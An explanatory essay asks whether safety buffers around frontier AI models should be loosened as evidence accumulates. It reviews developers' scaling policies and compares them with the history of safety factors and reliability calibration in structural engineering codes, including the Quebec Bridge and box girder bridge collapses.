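# Should safety buffers around frontier AI shrink as evidence accumulates?

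## What a safety buffer is and the ways it can be loosened

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They usually set these tests to trigger protective action before a model reaches the level of ability they fear. The gap between the trigger point and that level is a safety buffer. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, included a buffer in the first published policy of this kind because developers train models in large steps and serious testing takes time. A company that meant to stop exactly at the dangerous level could easily pass it before anyone noticed.

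Suppose a developer gives each new model 100 questions on planning laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Biosecurity experts estimate that a model able to answer about 80 of them could give real help to a novice who wanted to make a weapon, so the developer requires stronger protections at a score of 50. Over the next three years, several models score above 50 and nobody uses one in an attack, while the protections cost money and get in the way of legitimate biologists. A manager then proposes raising the threshold from 50 to 70.

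Developers have foreseen requests to loosen safety buffers. Anthropic's 2023 rules required the company to pause training if a model triggered a test and the next level of protection was not ready. If analysis then showed that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to dangerous, staff could write new tests and amend the policy before training resumed. Similarly, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company update its alert threshold so that the "safety buffer remains appropriate", provided the risks remain acceptable and the model's abilities are still far from the feared level. Google may also adjust the threshold, or test more often, if fast progress has made the buffer inadequate. Both companies tied the change to an examination of the model, and neither listed years without incident as sufficient grounds for moving the threshold.

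Recent decisions about the newest models have become more cautious. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

### The terms

A *margin* is the gap that people keep between expected conditions and the point of danger. A driver who carries fuel for 400 kilometres on a 300-kilometre road has a margin of 100 kilometres. Structural engineers usually measure the margin with a *safety factor*, the ratio of required strength to expected load. *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (Galambos, 1972) works through the example of a beam that had to carry 1.7 times its specified load under one part of the 1969 American steel specification.

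A *scaling policy* is a developer's published set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compared twelve such policies and found that all twelve included safeguards for released models, but only nine included capability thresholds. The policies were mostly voluntary at first, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, they served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

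A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. No test directly measures what a model would enable someone to do, so the score of 80 in the example above is only the experts' estimate of where the threshold lies.

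A *warning trigger* is a test result, set below the capability threshold, that calls for action. In the example, it is the score of 50. Google calls its triggers "alert thresholds" and places them "marginally earlier" than the feared level because a model could reach that level before the next round of assessment.

*Safeguards* are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft. They are usually stricter at higher capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model that reaches the "High" threshold. If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

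*Effective compute* is training computation adjusted for better methods, a rough measure of how far a model has advanced. If a developer uses three times the computation and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. In 2023, Anthropic used this scale to decide when to test its models, with a new round of tests after every fourfold increase.

*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance during a test. A tester might ask the model to reason step by step, or collect many answers and keep the best one. Skipping this makes a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its public log of policy changes that some of its tests under the first policy had lacked these two basic techniques, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

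### Four ways to loosen the rules

People often use "relaxing the buffer" to mean different changes. A developer can narrow the gap between trigger and threshold, raise the threshold, test less often, or weaken the safeguards required at the threshold. Each change removes a different protection and so needs its own justification.

**Narrowing the gap.** The manager's proposal narrows the gap by moving the trigger from 50 to 70. The threshold stays at 80, so the buffer falls from 30 points to 10. The gap can also narrow while every written number stays the same. If testers put less effort into elicitation, a model that could score 65 may score only 50, and half the buffer will be gone by the time the model reaches the trigger. A developer may also stop stating how wide the gap should be. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a buffer of six times effective compute, but it dropped that figure the following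 year. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic asked only that a model be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a gap described that way had shrunk.

**Raising the threshold.** The developer changes its view of what is dangerous. If the experts revise their estimate from 80 to 90 and the developer moves the trigger from 50 to 60 to match, the buffer is still 30 points wide, but models can become more capable before anyone has to act. This may be justified. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a model might later need weaker measures if society's defences against biological or cyber attacks improved. In October 2024 it also changed its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help) to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that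 the ability, at the level first chosen, did not require the stronger standard.

A change of wording can also raise a threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its definition of novel chemical and biological weapons production to follow the threat of concern more closely. The new definition depends on whether a model can stand in for scarce human experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this narrows the definition by leaving out other ways a model could help. If he is right, a model that is dangerous in one of those other ways would no longer meet the definition. A table of scores would not show this change, so anyone comparing two versions of a policy has to compare the definitions.

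**Testing less often.** A trigger works only if somebody runs the test, so Google DeepMind (2024) committed to testing often enough to get warning before a model reached the feared level. Suppose scores in the example rise by 10 points every three months, and a model scores 49 today, just under the trigger. If the developer tests again in three months, the model will score 59, which is 21 points below the feared level. If the developer waits six months, the model will score 69, leaving 11 points, and after nine months only one point will be left.

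In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six, but it still requires a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Its reason was that the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often rather than well. The trade-off is real, because a rushed test with poor elicitation can underestimate a model's score by more points than the model gains in a few months. But the argument holds only if the extra time produces better tests, which a reviewer can check by comparing the elicitation before and after the change.

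A developer can also **weaken the safeguards** it requires once a model reaches a threshold, while leaving the trigger, the threshold and the timetable unchanged. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its stronger security standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders or by any insider working under a state's direction. It had previously excluded only the most sophisticated state-directed insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. Google accepts weaker safeguards where data suggest that attempted misuse is unlikely. This is where Google's rules formally allow a record of few incidents to count, and it affects only the safeguards.

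Strong safeguards use computation and delay work, which helps explain the pressure to relax them. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and kept many training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computation as the work being monitored.

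Changes that look harmless individually can be unsafe in combination. With the manager's trigger of 70 and quarterly tests, a model that scores 69 today reaches 79 by the next test, barely under the threshold. With the old trigger of 50 and tests every six months, the developer still has a margin of 11 points. With both changes, a model can go from 69 to 89 between tests, well into the range the experts feared. A committee that approved the two proposals in separate meetings might miss the combined effect.

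### Less uncertainty or more accepted risk

A developer may shrink a safety buffer for two different reasons. It may have learned enough that a smaller buffer now gives the same protection as the old one, or it may have decided to accept more risk.

A traveller drives to the airport every week and is willing to miss about one flight in a hundred. The drive usually takes 45 minutes, but she does not know how bad the traffic can get, so she allows 90. Over four years she times 200 drives and finds that only two took more than 65 minutes. She can now allow 65 minutes and still expect to miss about one flight in a hundred. She has reduced her margin because she is less uncertain about the traffic, without changing the risk she accepts.

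Her colleague has the same records but allows only 55 minutes because he hates waiting at airports. That would have been too little on 20 of the 200 drives, so he can expect to miss one flight in ten. This may be sensible if his tickets are cheap to change. He can estimate the risk from the records, but accepting it is his choice. If he is also driving three other people to the airport, they have a fair claim to be consulted about it.

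An observer can see that both travellers now leave home later, but not why. Outsiders likewise can't tell whether a developer narrowed its buffer because it learned more or because it accepted more risk, so a reviewer has to ask for the level of risk before and after the change. Anthropic said it demoted the autonomous-replication threshold because it had learned something: it believed it understood the threat better. Google, by contrast, counts the added risk of a release as likely low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. That may be true, but it changes which risk the company counts and is not evidence that the model is less dangerous than people had thought. In 2023 Anthropic refused to let rivals' models lower its own safety levels in this way, because it feared a race to the bottom. With AI, most of the people who would bear a larger risk are also outside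 the company that accepts it.

The airport example also shows why the manager's three quiet years are weaker evidence than they seem. If the traveller had always allowed 90 minutes, caught every flight, and never noted how long the drive took, she would know that 90 minutes is enough but very little about whether 65 would be. The developer's quiet years likewise passed with the trigger at 50 and the protections switched on.

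### Why structural engineering is the comparison

Engineers who design buildings and bridges have faced the same request for generations and have documented their answers at length. Galambos wrote that their safety factors grew out of past successes and failures, along with research on how structures behave. He thought a single fixed factor was plainly defective because it didn't account for what engineers had since learned about loads and materials. In 1955 and 1956, committees of British and American engineers had reported on a more rational treatment of safety. Later work gave engineers a number called the reliability index, which expresses a safety margin in terms of uncertainty. They could use it to judge whether a smaller factor kept the same level of safety.

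Galambos wrote that engineers could measure the variation in steel strength or in wind, but they could not adequately quantify mistakes in fabrication and construction, so they still needed judgment there. Nobody had complained seriously and consistently about the American steel specification, in use since 1921, so he took its chance of failure to be at least acceptable. This is close to the manager's argument, but Galambos had half a century of ordinary buildings as evidence.

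One weakness of the comparison is that data on one generation of AI models may be a poorer guide to the next than data on one batch of steel is to another. An engineer can test hundreds of samples of a steel that will be much the same next year. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the laboratory biosafety rules on which it modelled its levels cover existing pathogens, whereas its own higher levels concerned systems that nobody had yet built.

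## How structural codes reduced their safety factors

American engineers lowered the safety factor for steel beams in 1936 because, after thirteen years of use, they judged it too high. They could not calculate how safe the beams were before or after the change. By 1980 engineers had a method for doing so, and they used it to propose separate factors for each kind of load and material. The new factors mostly moved margin from designs with plenty to those with little, and left the average about the same.

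### One factor set by judgement

For most of the twentieth century, engineers relied on *allowable stress design*. The engineer adds up the loads a beam will normally carry, calculates the stress they cause (the force on each square inch of material), and checks that this stress stays below a fixed fraction of the material's strength. For steel, the strength used is usually the yield stress, at which the metal begins to stretch permanently. If steel yields at 33,000 pounds per square inch (psi) and the code allows 18,000, the safety factor is 33,000 divided by 18,000, or 1.83.

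Committees chose the fractions from experience. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), the fractions reflected the profession's feeling about how much each material varied. The 1951 American concrete code allowed stresses of between 0.225 and 0.45 of the concrete's strength, and half the yield stress of the reinforcing bars. Timber codes allowed only 0.2 to 0.25 of the short-term strength of small, flawless samples.

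Some loads are more uncertain than others, but a single safety factor applies the same margin to all of them. Engineers can calculate the *dead load*, the weight of the structure and its permanent fittings, quite closely from drawings. Snow, wind and the *live load* of people and furniture are much harder to predict. A heavy concrete slab roof is therefore less likely to fail than a thin folded plate roof designed for the same snow and allowable stresses, because dead load makes up more of the slab's total load.

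The problem is worse when two loads oppose each other. Suppose a tower's weight squeezes one side of its base with 400 psi while the design wind pulls on that side with 500 psi. The net tension is 100 psi, and the material can stand 200, so the safety factor seems to be 2. But a wind force only 20% greater than expected raises the pull to 600 psi and the net tension to 200, and the material fails. The National Bureau of Standards cites an earlier analysis that attributed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this effect.

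### The reductions in steel

The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) adopted its first national specification in June 1923. *History of Steel Beam Design*, a 1977 review by Galambos, traces the safety factor for beams from an 1890 textbook to the 1969 specification.

| Source | Yield stress (psi) | Allowable stress (psi) | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, 1890 | 28,600 | 14,300 | 2.00 |
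| Handbook, 1918 | 27,500 | 16,000 | 1.72 |
| AISC, 1923 | 33,000 | 18,000 | 1.83 |
| AISC, 1936 and 1949 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 1.65 |
| AISC, 1963 and 1969 | 36,000 | 21,700 | 1.67 |

The allowable stress rose at every step, but the safety factor did not always fall. Between 1918 and 1923, the allowable stress rose from 16,000 to 18,000 psi, but the yield stress that engineers could count on rose more, so the safety factor grew. Someone looking only at the allowable stress would have thought the code had been relaxed.

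The 1936 change was a real reduction, because a beam of the same steel could now carry the same load with about 10% less material. Galambos says the factor was lowered because, after 13 years, it had become apparent that 1.83 was too high. He gives no statistics for this, and the probability theory that could have been used to test it dates from the 1950s. The judgement seems to have been sound, since the profession kept essentially the same factor for the next four decades.

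Later savings came mainly from better knowledge of how beams behave. Galambos designed a two-span beam under the 1923 and 1976 rules and found that the 1976 design needed about half as much steel. The lower safety factor accounts for only a small part of the saving. Engineers also had more beam shapes to choose from and a better theory of how an unbraced beam twists sideways. From 1961 they could count on the strength that a stocky beam still has after its outer edge begins to yield. Each of these changes let them leave out steel that had made up for crude calculations.

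The wartime reduction had a different justification, which was to make the most of a reduced supply of steel. The War Production Board issued its *National emergency specifications for design, fabrication and erection of structural steel* on 10 September 1942. According to *Proposed revisions to AISC Design Guide 15 historical shapes*, a post on an engineers' forum, the wartime rules significantly raised the allowable stresses for steel members and for certain bolts, rivets and welds. A month later, the Board issued its *National Emergency Specifications for the Design of Reinforced Concrete Buildings* (1942), which let a senior official authorise departures from the rules on request.

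The wartime rules accepted more risk in exchange for more buildings, since scarcity did not make steel stronger or loads lighter. That may well have been the right decision in 1942. According to the forum post, the higher allowable stresses ended in February 1946, after the emergency had passed, and the 1949 specification had the same safety factor of 1.65 as the 1936 one.

### The reductions in concrete

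Concrete designers had earlier begun to give each load its own multiplier. In *load and resistance factor design*, the engineer multiplies each load by a *load factor*, usually above 1, and the calculated strength by a *resistance factor*, usually below 1. The reduced strength must at least equal the sum of the increased loads. More uncertain loads get larger factors, and less predictable kinds of strength get smaller ones.

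The American Concrete Institute's 1963 code multiplied dead load by 1.5 and live load by 1.8. The 1971 code reduced these factors to 1.4 and 1.7, and the 2002 code to 1.2 and 1.6. All three multiplied the bending strength of an ordinary beam by 0.9. For a beam with equal dead and live loads, the overall safety factor therefore fell from 1.83 in 1963 (the average of 1.5 and 1.8, divided by 0.9) to 1.72 in 1971 and 1.56 in 2002.

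The National Bureau of Standards wrote in 1980 that committees had chosen factors like those of 1971 more or less by subjective judgement. In 2002, the concrete committee adopted the load factors of the national load standard so that engineers could use one set of factors for buildings that combine concrete with other materials.

The committee also lowered several resistance factors in 2002, so the margin fell less than the load factors alone suggest. With equal dead and live loads, the overall factor fell by about a tenth where the resistance factor stayed the same. For common columns, the resistance factor went from 0.70 to 0.65, and the overall factor fell only from 2.21 to 2.15. For shear, the sideways force that can split a beam near its supports, the resistance factor went from 0.85 to 0.75, and the overall factor rose slightly, from 1.82 to 1.87.

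### The reliability index

The reliability index makes it possible to compare margins of this kind. In 1978 Pinkham and Hansell, in *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings*, gave a version that is simple enough to work by hand:

index = ln(mean strength / mean load) / √(Vr² + Vq²)

Vr and Vq are the relative scatter of the strength and the load, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A value of 0.10 means that results typically differ from the average by about 10%. The top of the formula measures how far average strength exceeds average load, on a logarithmic scale, and the bottom combines the two scatter values. A higher index means a lower chance that the load will exceed the strength.

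The formula can be turned round to find the strength that a chosen index requires:

mean strength / mean load = e^(index × √(Vr² + Vq²))

Suppose a beam's target index is 3, the scatter in strength is 0.15 and the scatter in load is 0.20. The combined scatter is the square root of 0.15² + 0.20², which is 0.25. The average strength must then be e^(3 × 0.25), or 2.12, times the average load. If better data and better manufacturing cut the two scatters to 0.09 and 0.12, the combined scatter falls to 0.15 and the required ratio to e^(3 × 0.15), or 1.57. The engineer can use 26% less strength and keep the index at 3.

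If the engineer cuts the ratio to 1.57 while the combined scatter is still 0.25, the index falls to 1.8. Under the usual assumption about the shape of the distributions, the calculated chance of failure rises from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 28, though the structure would look the same. When someone proposes a smaller margin because of new knowledge, we can therefore ask which scatter has shrunk, and by how much.

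The effect of new data on the required ratio depends on which uncertainty they reduce. If manufacturers cut the scatter in strength from 0.15 to 0.09 but the load remains as unpredictable as before, the ratio falls only from 2.12 to 1.93. Even perfectly uniform beams would need a ratio of 1.82, so further research on strength, the better-understood quantity, soon does little to lower the ratio.

In *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), Galambos used the index to compare three ways of designing the same steel floor beam. The traditional allowable-stress rules in the 1978 specification required a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot, with an index of 5.6. An alternative method in the same specification and the proposed new rules both led to a beam weighing 50 pounds per foot, with an index of 3.5. Galambos assumed an average strength of 1.17 times the nominal value, but his data give 1.11.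 Correcting this lowers the indices to roughly 5.3 and 3.2, and the gap between them remains. The old safety factors had not shown engineers that the two approved methods differed greatly in safety.

The index leaves out the human mistakes that Galambos had already called hard to quantify. He described the index as "notional" and warned against confusing it with the rate of actual structural failures, which result from errors and omissions.

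### How the 1980 study set the new factors

Bruce Ellingwood and three colleagues, including Galambos, carried out the study for the National Bureau of Standards. They wanted one set of load factors that would work for steel, concrete, timber, aluminium and masonry. They started by collecting data on everything that enters the index. For the strength of a steel beam they combined three sources of variation:

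- The steel itself was on average 5% stronger than specified, with a scatter of 0.10.
- The dimensions matched the handbook on average, with a scatter of 0.05.
- Beams in tests were on average 2% stronger than theory predicted, with a scatter of 0.06.

Multiplying the averages gives a mean strength 1.07 times the nominal value, and combining the scatters with the formula gives 0.13. Dead load averaged 5% above the design value, with a scatter of 0.10. The heaviest live load in 50 years matched the specified value on average but had a scatter of 0.25. The scatter was 0.37 for wind and greater than 1 for earthquakes.

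The team then calculated the index of designs that engineers already accepted. Unlike the formula above, its method allowed for the shape of each distribution, but the two gave similar results. Typical beams under dead and live load had indices near 3, but other designs varied widely. Some brick walls had indices above 7, while concrete beams with the minimum reinforcement against shear had an index of about 2. A steel beam that had to resist earthquakes had an index of 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles.

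The team used these results to choose targets of 3.0 for dead load combined with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. Basing the new rules' level of safety on existing structures that people already regard as satisfactory is called *calibration*.

The low targets for wind and earthquakes are hard to defend on the numbers alone. The team suggested that real buildings might be safer than calculated, because walls and cladding share the load and a weak member can transfer some of its load to stronger ones nearby. It also recognised that the profession might choose to raise the lower targets instead. It concluded that its report was not the place to decide this and kept the existing levels.

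Calibration therefore cannot show that the old level of safety was right. ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), a magazine column by the engineer Dennis Mertz, describes how the American bridge code set its target index in the same way. A sample of bridges designed under the previous code had an average calculated failure rate of about 2 in 10,000 for each member. That corresponds to an index of 3.5, so the code writers made 3.5 the target. Mertz pointed out that the older practice rested on subjective safety factors and that the level of safety was still "relatively subjective". The argument for that level is that bridges had proved safe over 75 years, and it would be much weaker for a new kind of structure with no such history.

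After setting its targets, the National Bureau of Standards team had to turn them into factors that designers could use without probability theory. For each common mix of loads, it calculated the strength that would give exactly the target index. It then searched for the fixed factors that came closest to requiring those strengths. The team gave common designs more weight than rare ones and treated requiring too much strength as seriously as requiring too little. It acknowledged that its figures for how often each mix occurred were best estimates made without extensive data.

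The team used judgement to set the final load factors. The best calculated factor for dead load was about 1.10, but the team doubted that the profession would accept a number that low and chose 1.2. For live load, either 1.6 or 1.7 would have worked. The team chose 1.6, which left the committees for each material a little more freedom in setting their resistance factors.

Those committees had to derive a resistance factor from their own test data. Pinkham and Hansell give a simple formula for this step:

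resistance factor = (mean strength / nominal strength) × e^(−0.55 × index × Vr)

For a steel beam with a mean of 1.07, a target of 3 and a scatter of 0.13, the factor is 0.86. If manufacturers reduced the scatter to 0.08, the factor would rise to 0.94 and the code would allow the same beam to carry more load. This gives an industry a reason to make its products more uniform and prevents it from claiming credit for another industry's improvement.

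### Where the margin went

The old rule for steel multiplied the total load by a single factor of 1.67. Under the new rules, 0.9 times the strength must equal at least 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the live load. If the dead load is 1 and the live load is 3, the new rules give 1.2 plus 4.8, or 6.0, which divided by 0.9 is a required strength of about 6.67. The old rule requires the same strength, 1.67 times the total load of 4.

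If the dead load is 3 and the live load is 1, the new sum is 3.6 plus 1.6, or 5.2. The required strength is then 5.78, about 13% less than the old 6.67. The heavier structure gets the reduction because a larger share of its load is predictable. The table extends the comparison and gives strengths in multiples of the smaller load.

| Loads on the member | Old required strength | New required strength | Change |
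|---|---|---|---|
| Live load 5 times dead load | 10.00 | 10.22 | +2% |
| Live load 3 times dead load | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Equal loads | 3.33 | 3.11 | −7% |
| Dead load 3 times live load | 6.67 | 5.78 | −13% |

Calibration kept the average, but most of the rows show no change or a reduction because they use a resistance factor of 0.9, which American steel designers adopted after the study. The National Bureau of Standards had used 0.85 in its main example. With that figure, a typical roof beam needed 4% more bending capacity than under the old rules, and a typical floor beam needed 4% less. Some beams that also had to resist strong wind needed up to 18% more. The Bureau's team intended the new designs to be "essentially the same, in an overall sense" as the old ones because it thought codes should change cautiously.

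Raising the resistance factor from 0.85 to 0.9 lowers the reliability index of a typical steel beam from about 2.8 to 2.5. This was within the range of existing practice, but the data did not require accepting somewhat less safety than the target of 3.0. That was a choice, and the study's charts let a committee see how much it would reduce safety before making it.

The main gain was consistency. In a representative set of steel beams, the index ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old specification and from 2.5 to 3.0 with the proposed factors and the resistance factor of 0.85. Two years earlier, Pinkham and Hansell had similarly called existing steel design safe but "surprisingly variable". Engineers could remove material from designs with unusually high indices and use some of it where the index was low, and the average structure would hardly change.

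### Higher targets for worse failures

A uniform index would be a mistake where some failures do much more harm than others. The National Bureau of Standards team listed the consequences of a failure and the warning it gives among the factors a committee should consider when choosing a target. A well-designed concrete beam sags and cracks before it gives way, so people may have time to leave or prop it up, but a shear failure can come suddenly. The team's examples used a target index of 3.0 for gradual failures and 3.5 for sudden ones.

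The second figure showed a weakness in existing practice. Concrete beams with shear reinforcement had indices of only about 2, and raising them to 3.5 would have required cutting the resistance factor from the concrete code's 0.85 to between 0.60 and 0.70. The method that justified smaller margins for heavy steel structures thus supported a larger margin for these beams.

Connections such as bolts and welds have the highest reliability targets, because strengthening a connection costs little compared with the damage its failure can do. Pinkham and Hansell report a recommended index of 4.5 for connections, against 3.0 for the members they join. With a combined scatter of 0.20, an index of 3.0 requires a strength-to-load ratio of 1.82 and an index of 4.5 requires 2.46. Code writers treated 4.5 as adjustable, and the factors that Galambos tabulated in 1981 gave connections an index of roughly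 4.0. For one common type of bolt in shear, lowering the index from 4.5 to 4.0 raises the resistance factor from 0.59 to 0.65.

A code can allow a higher chance of failure when the only consequence is a vibrating floor or a cracked ceiling. The load factors in the 1980 study do not cover those cases.

### What later data did to the factors

Calibration let engineers update a code when better data arrived, and the updates did not always reduce the margin. The first version of the modern American bridge code relied on a Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 trucks because no other reliable data existed. *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* (Nowak and Iatsko, 2017) drew on records of 34 million vehicles from 37 locations in 18 states, and recommended lowering the live load factor from 1.75 to 1.6 and the main dead load factor from 1.25 to 1.2.

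They also recommended lowering the resistance factor for steel girders from 1.0 to 0.9. For a girder with equal dead and live loads, the required strength would rise from 3.00 to 3.11 times the dead load, or about 4%, even though both load factors fell. The calculated reliability indices were already consistent at around 3.5, so the new data gave little reason to change the total margin. The data mainly showed that the old code had put almost all of that margin in the load factors.

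Newer tests showed that concrete and reinforcing steel had become more predictable over 30 years, and Nowak and Iatsko estimated that bridge girders could carry 5% to 10% more than the original calibration assumed. They left this gain out of their calculations because nobody had yet worked out what the material tests implied for whole girders.

Better data can also reveal that a structure is less safe than thought. The 1980 study put the scatter of the heaviest snow load in 50 years at 0.26, using eight sites in the northern United States. In *Keeping Pace with Evolving Load Standards*, Rosowsky, Gromala and Line (2006) used newer regional figures between 0.53 and 0.60, based on more years of records and better statistical methods. In some cases the calculated reliability index of wooden members fell. The index ranged from 1.9 to 3.5 across the wood designs they examined, while an earlier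 committee had aimed for 2.3 to 2.5. They called for updated load models in future calibrations, but did not conclude that wooden buildings were unsafe.

### Lower factors earned by inspection

The reductions described so far apply to every structure of a given type. A code can also allow a smaller margin for a particular structure if someone has checked it. For example, when an inspector supervises the building of brick walls, the joints are fuller and the walls straighter, so the walls are stronger on average and vary less in strength. The National Bureau of Standards team calculated an index of 7.4 for one inspected brick wall and 4.7 for the same wall without inspection, and recommended that future masonry codes keep distinguishing between inspected and uninspected work.

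Existing bridges are a second case. ASPIRE notes that American engineers aim for a reliability index of 3.5 when they design a new bridge but accept 2.5 in one of the standard ratings for a bridge already in service. The Canadian Highway Bridge Design Code is more explicit. Its target for an existing bridge ranges from 4.0 down to 2.5, depending on whether a member would fail suddenly, whether the rest of the bridge would survive its loss, and how well the evaluator knows its condition. For a given kind of member, the target is highest if nobody can inspect it, and up to half a point lower if the evaluator has personally directed the inspection and used the results in the calculation. With a combined scatter of 0.20, a half-point reduction lowers the required strength by about a tenth.

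Annex A of Eurocode 2, the European standard for concrete structures, specifies how far engineers may reduce safety factors for each kind of evidence. Engineers normally divide the strength of concrete by 1.5 and that of reinforcing steel by 1.15. If the builder's quality control keeps errors in the dimensions within tighter limits than usual, the factor for steel may fall to 1.10. If tests also show that the scatter in concrete strength is no more than 10%, the factor for concrete may fall to 1.4. Testing the concrete in the finished structure can justify a further reduction, but only to 1.3.

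## How reduced structural margins led to failures

Some structures failed after engineers deliberately cut a safety margin, and others after a margin disappeared unnoticed. The two most famous cases, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, happened before engineers had reliability data, so they show what can happen when confidence rests on experience instead. Calibrated design codes have a better record so far, but critics have found a serious gap in how they treat large concrete members.

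### Designing beyond experience

In 1900 the American engineer Theodore Cooper advised the Quebec Bridge Company to lengthen the main span of its planned bridge over the St Lawrence from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, which would make it the longest cantilever span in the world. His advice depended on changes to the specification, and he later raised the permitted stress in the steel to 21,000 psi under ordinary trains and 24,000 psi under very heavy ones. Griggs's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* gives the usual limit as 16,000 psi. The real increase was smaller than the difference between these figures, because Cooper assumed heavier trains than other designers did. He also cut the design wind pressure from 56 pounds per square foot to 30, but this played no part in the bridge's collapse in 1907.

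The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) is not quite consistent about how unusual the new stresses were. Its main findings call them higher than any established by past practice, but an appendix notes that New York's bridge department had already adopted stresses as high for its own large bridges. The report is clear, however, that nobody had made the special tests needed to confirm the designers' judgement at this size.

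Peter Szlapka, who designed the bridge for the Phoenix Bridge Company, defended the higher stresses with an argument that code writers used again in 1980. He wrote that most of the load on so large a bridge would be its own weight, so the stresses were "fully justified". This argument works only if the designer knows the weight. Szlapka's office had estimated the weight for the shorter span and never corrected the estimate. The finished bridge would have weighed 325 meganewtons, 18% more than the calculated 276, according to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*.

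By early 1905 the drawings were complete enough to calculate the weight of one main section to within about 2%, but the commissioners found no sign that anyone had done so. Cooper learned in February 1906, when part of that section was already standing, that its weight had been underestimated. He estimated that the error raised the stresses by 7% to 10%, judged that the bridge was still safe, and let the work go on.

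The Quebec Bridge fell on 29 August 1907, before it was finished. Pearson and Delatte (2006), in *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, report that 75 workers died and 11 survived. The failure began in one of the lower chords, which carried the compression near the pier. Each chord had four upright steel ribs joined by light diagonal bars, called latticing, meant to make the ribs act as one column. The latticing was too weak, and the chord gave way at about three-quarters of its maximum working load.

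Engineers in 1903 did not know how strong latticing had to be. When the commissioners applied the published formulas to this chord, the required cross-section of a lattice bar ranged from 0.75 to 7.04 square inches. Szlapka had used one formula and added what he thought was a generous allowance. The commissioners wrote that if he had tried it with different assumptions, he would soon have seen how weak the theory was. The only explanation they could offer for his failure to do so was "the previous uniform success of compression members in service".

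After the collapse, the Phoenix company tested a one-third-scale model of the chord, which broke without warning. Corrected for friction in the testing machine and for the model's stronger rivets, the breaking stress was about 19,000 psi, close to the stress in the real chord when it failed. This breaking stress was well below Cooper's limit of 24,000 psi but about a fifth above the usual limit of 16,000. Under the old limit, the same latticing might have held even with the error in the weight. The comparison is rough, since a bulkier chord also needs stronger latticing, but it suggests that the old limit had been protecting against mistakes nobody had thought of.

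The company also lacked an effective outside check. In 1903 a government bridge engineer, R. C. Douglas, criticised the high stresses, but his superior sided with Cooper. The government then proposed to hire another engineer to approve the drawings. Cooper objected that this would make him a subordinate. Both companies supported him, and the government's approval became a formality.

In August 1907 the site inspector measured a rib that was 2¼ inches out of line, up from ¾ inch little more than a week earlier, but some engineers insisted it had always been bent. The trade journal ENR reports that a foreman halted work on 27 August and then changed his mind. The bridge company's chief engineer supported the decision to resume, partly because he feared losing the workforce for the season. On 29 August Cooper telegraphed an order to add no more load, and the bridge fell that afternoon.

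#### The box girder bridges

Steel box girders went through a similar period of rapid growth in the 1960s. A box girder is a hollow beam made of thin steel plates, stiffened on the inside. In November 1969, one buckled during construction of a bridge over the Danube in Vienna but did not collapse, according to Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse*. In June 1970, a span at Milford Haven in Wales collapsed and killed four people, and in October a collapse at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne killed 35. A bridge near Koblenz in Germany collapsed in November 1971, killing 12 people according to IStructE, the British structural engineers' institution.

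*Merrison revolutionised design after 1970 UK box girder collapses* (2018) reports that British designers had often applied old codes to these bridges without checking whether the codes suited the new scale and proportions. A thin steel plate under compression may buckle before it yields, which a thick plate usually does not, and small waves left by welding reduce the load the thin plate can take. *Box Girder Bridges*, a review of the West Gate and similar designs, concludes that builders could not control the shape of very large, thin plates, and that calculations for perfectly flat plates were not a useful guide. The formula for the reliability index would not have revealed this problem, because it allows only for scatter around the average strength, and the designers had the average wrong.

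At Melbourne's West Gate Bridge, two halves of a span did not line up, and workers loaded the higher one with heavy blocks to bring it down. A plate buckled under the blocks, and the span fell after workers removed bolts to straighten the plate. The Royal Commission on the collapse thought it misleading to blame the removal of the bolts alone. In passages reproduced by Museums Victoria, the commissioners wrote that the designers had not given the structure proper care or checked the contractor's plan for putting it up, so the margins during construction were inadequate. According to Google Arts & Culture's *Utterly Unnecessary*, they found no unexpected failure of untested material and blamed mistakes, miscalculation and poor communication. The collapse is therefore as much a case of human error as of extrapolation.

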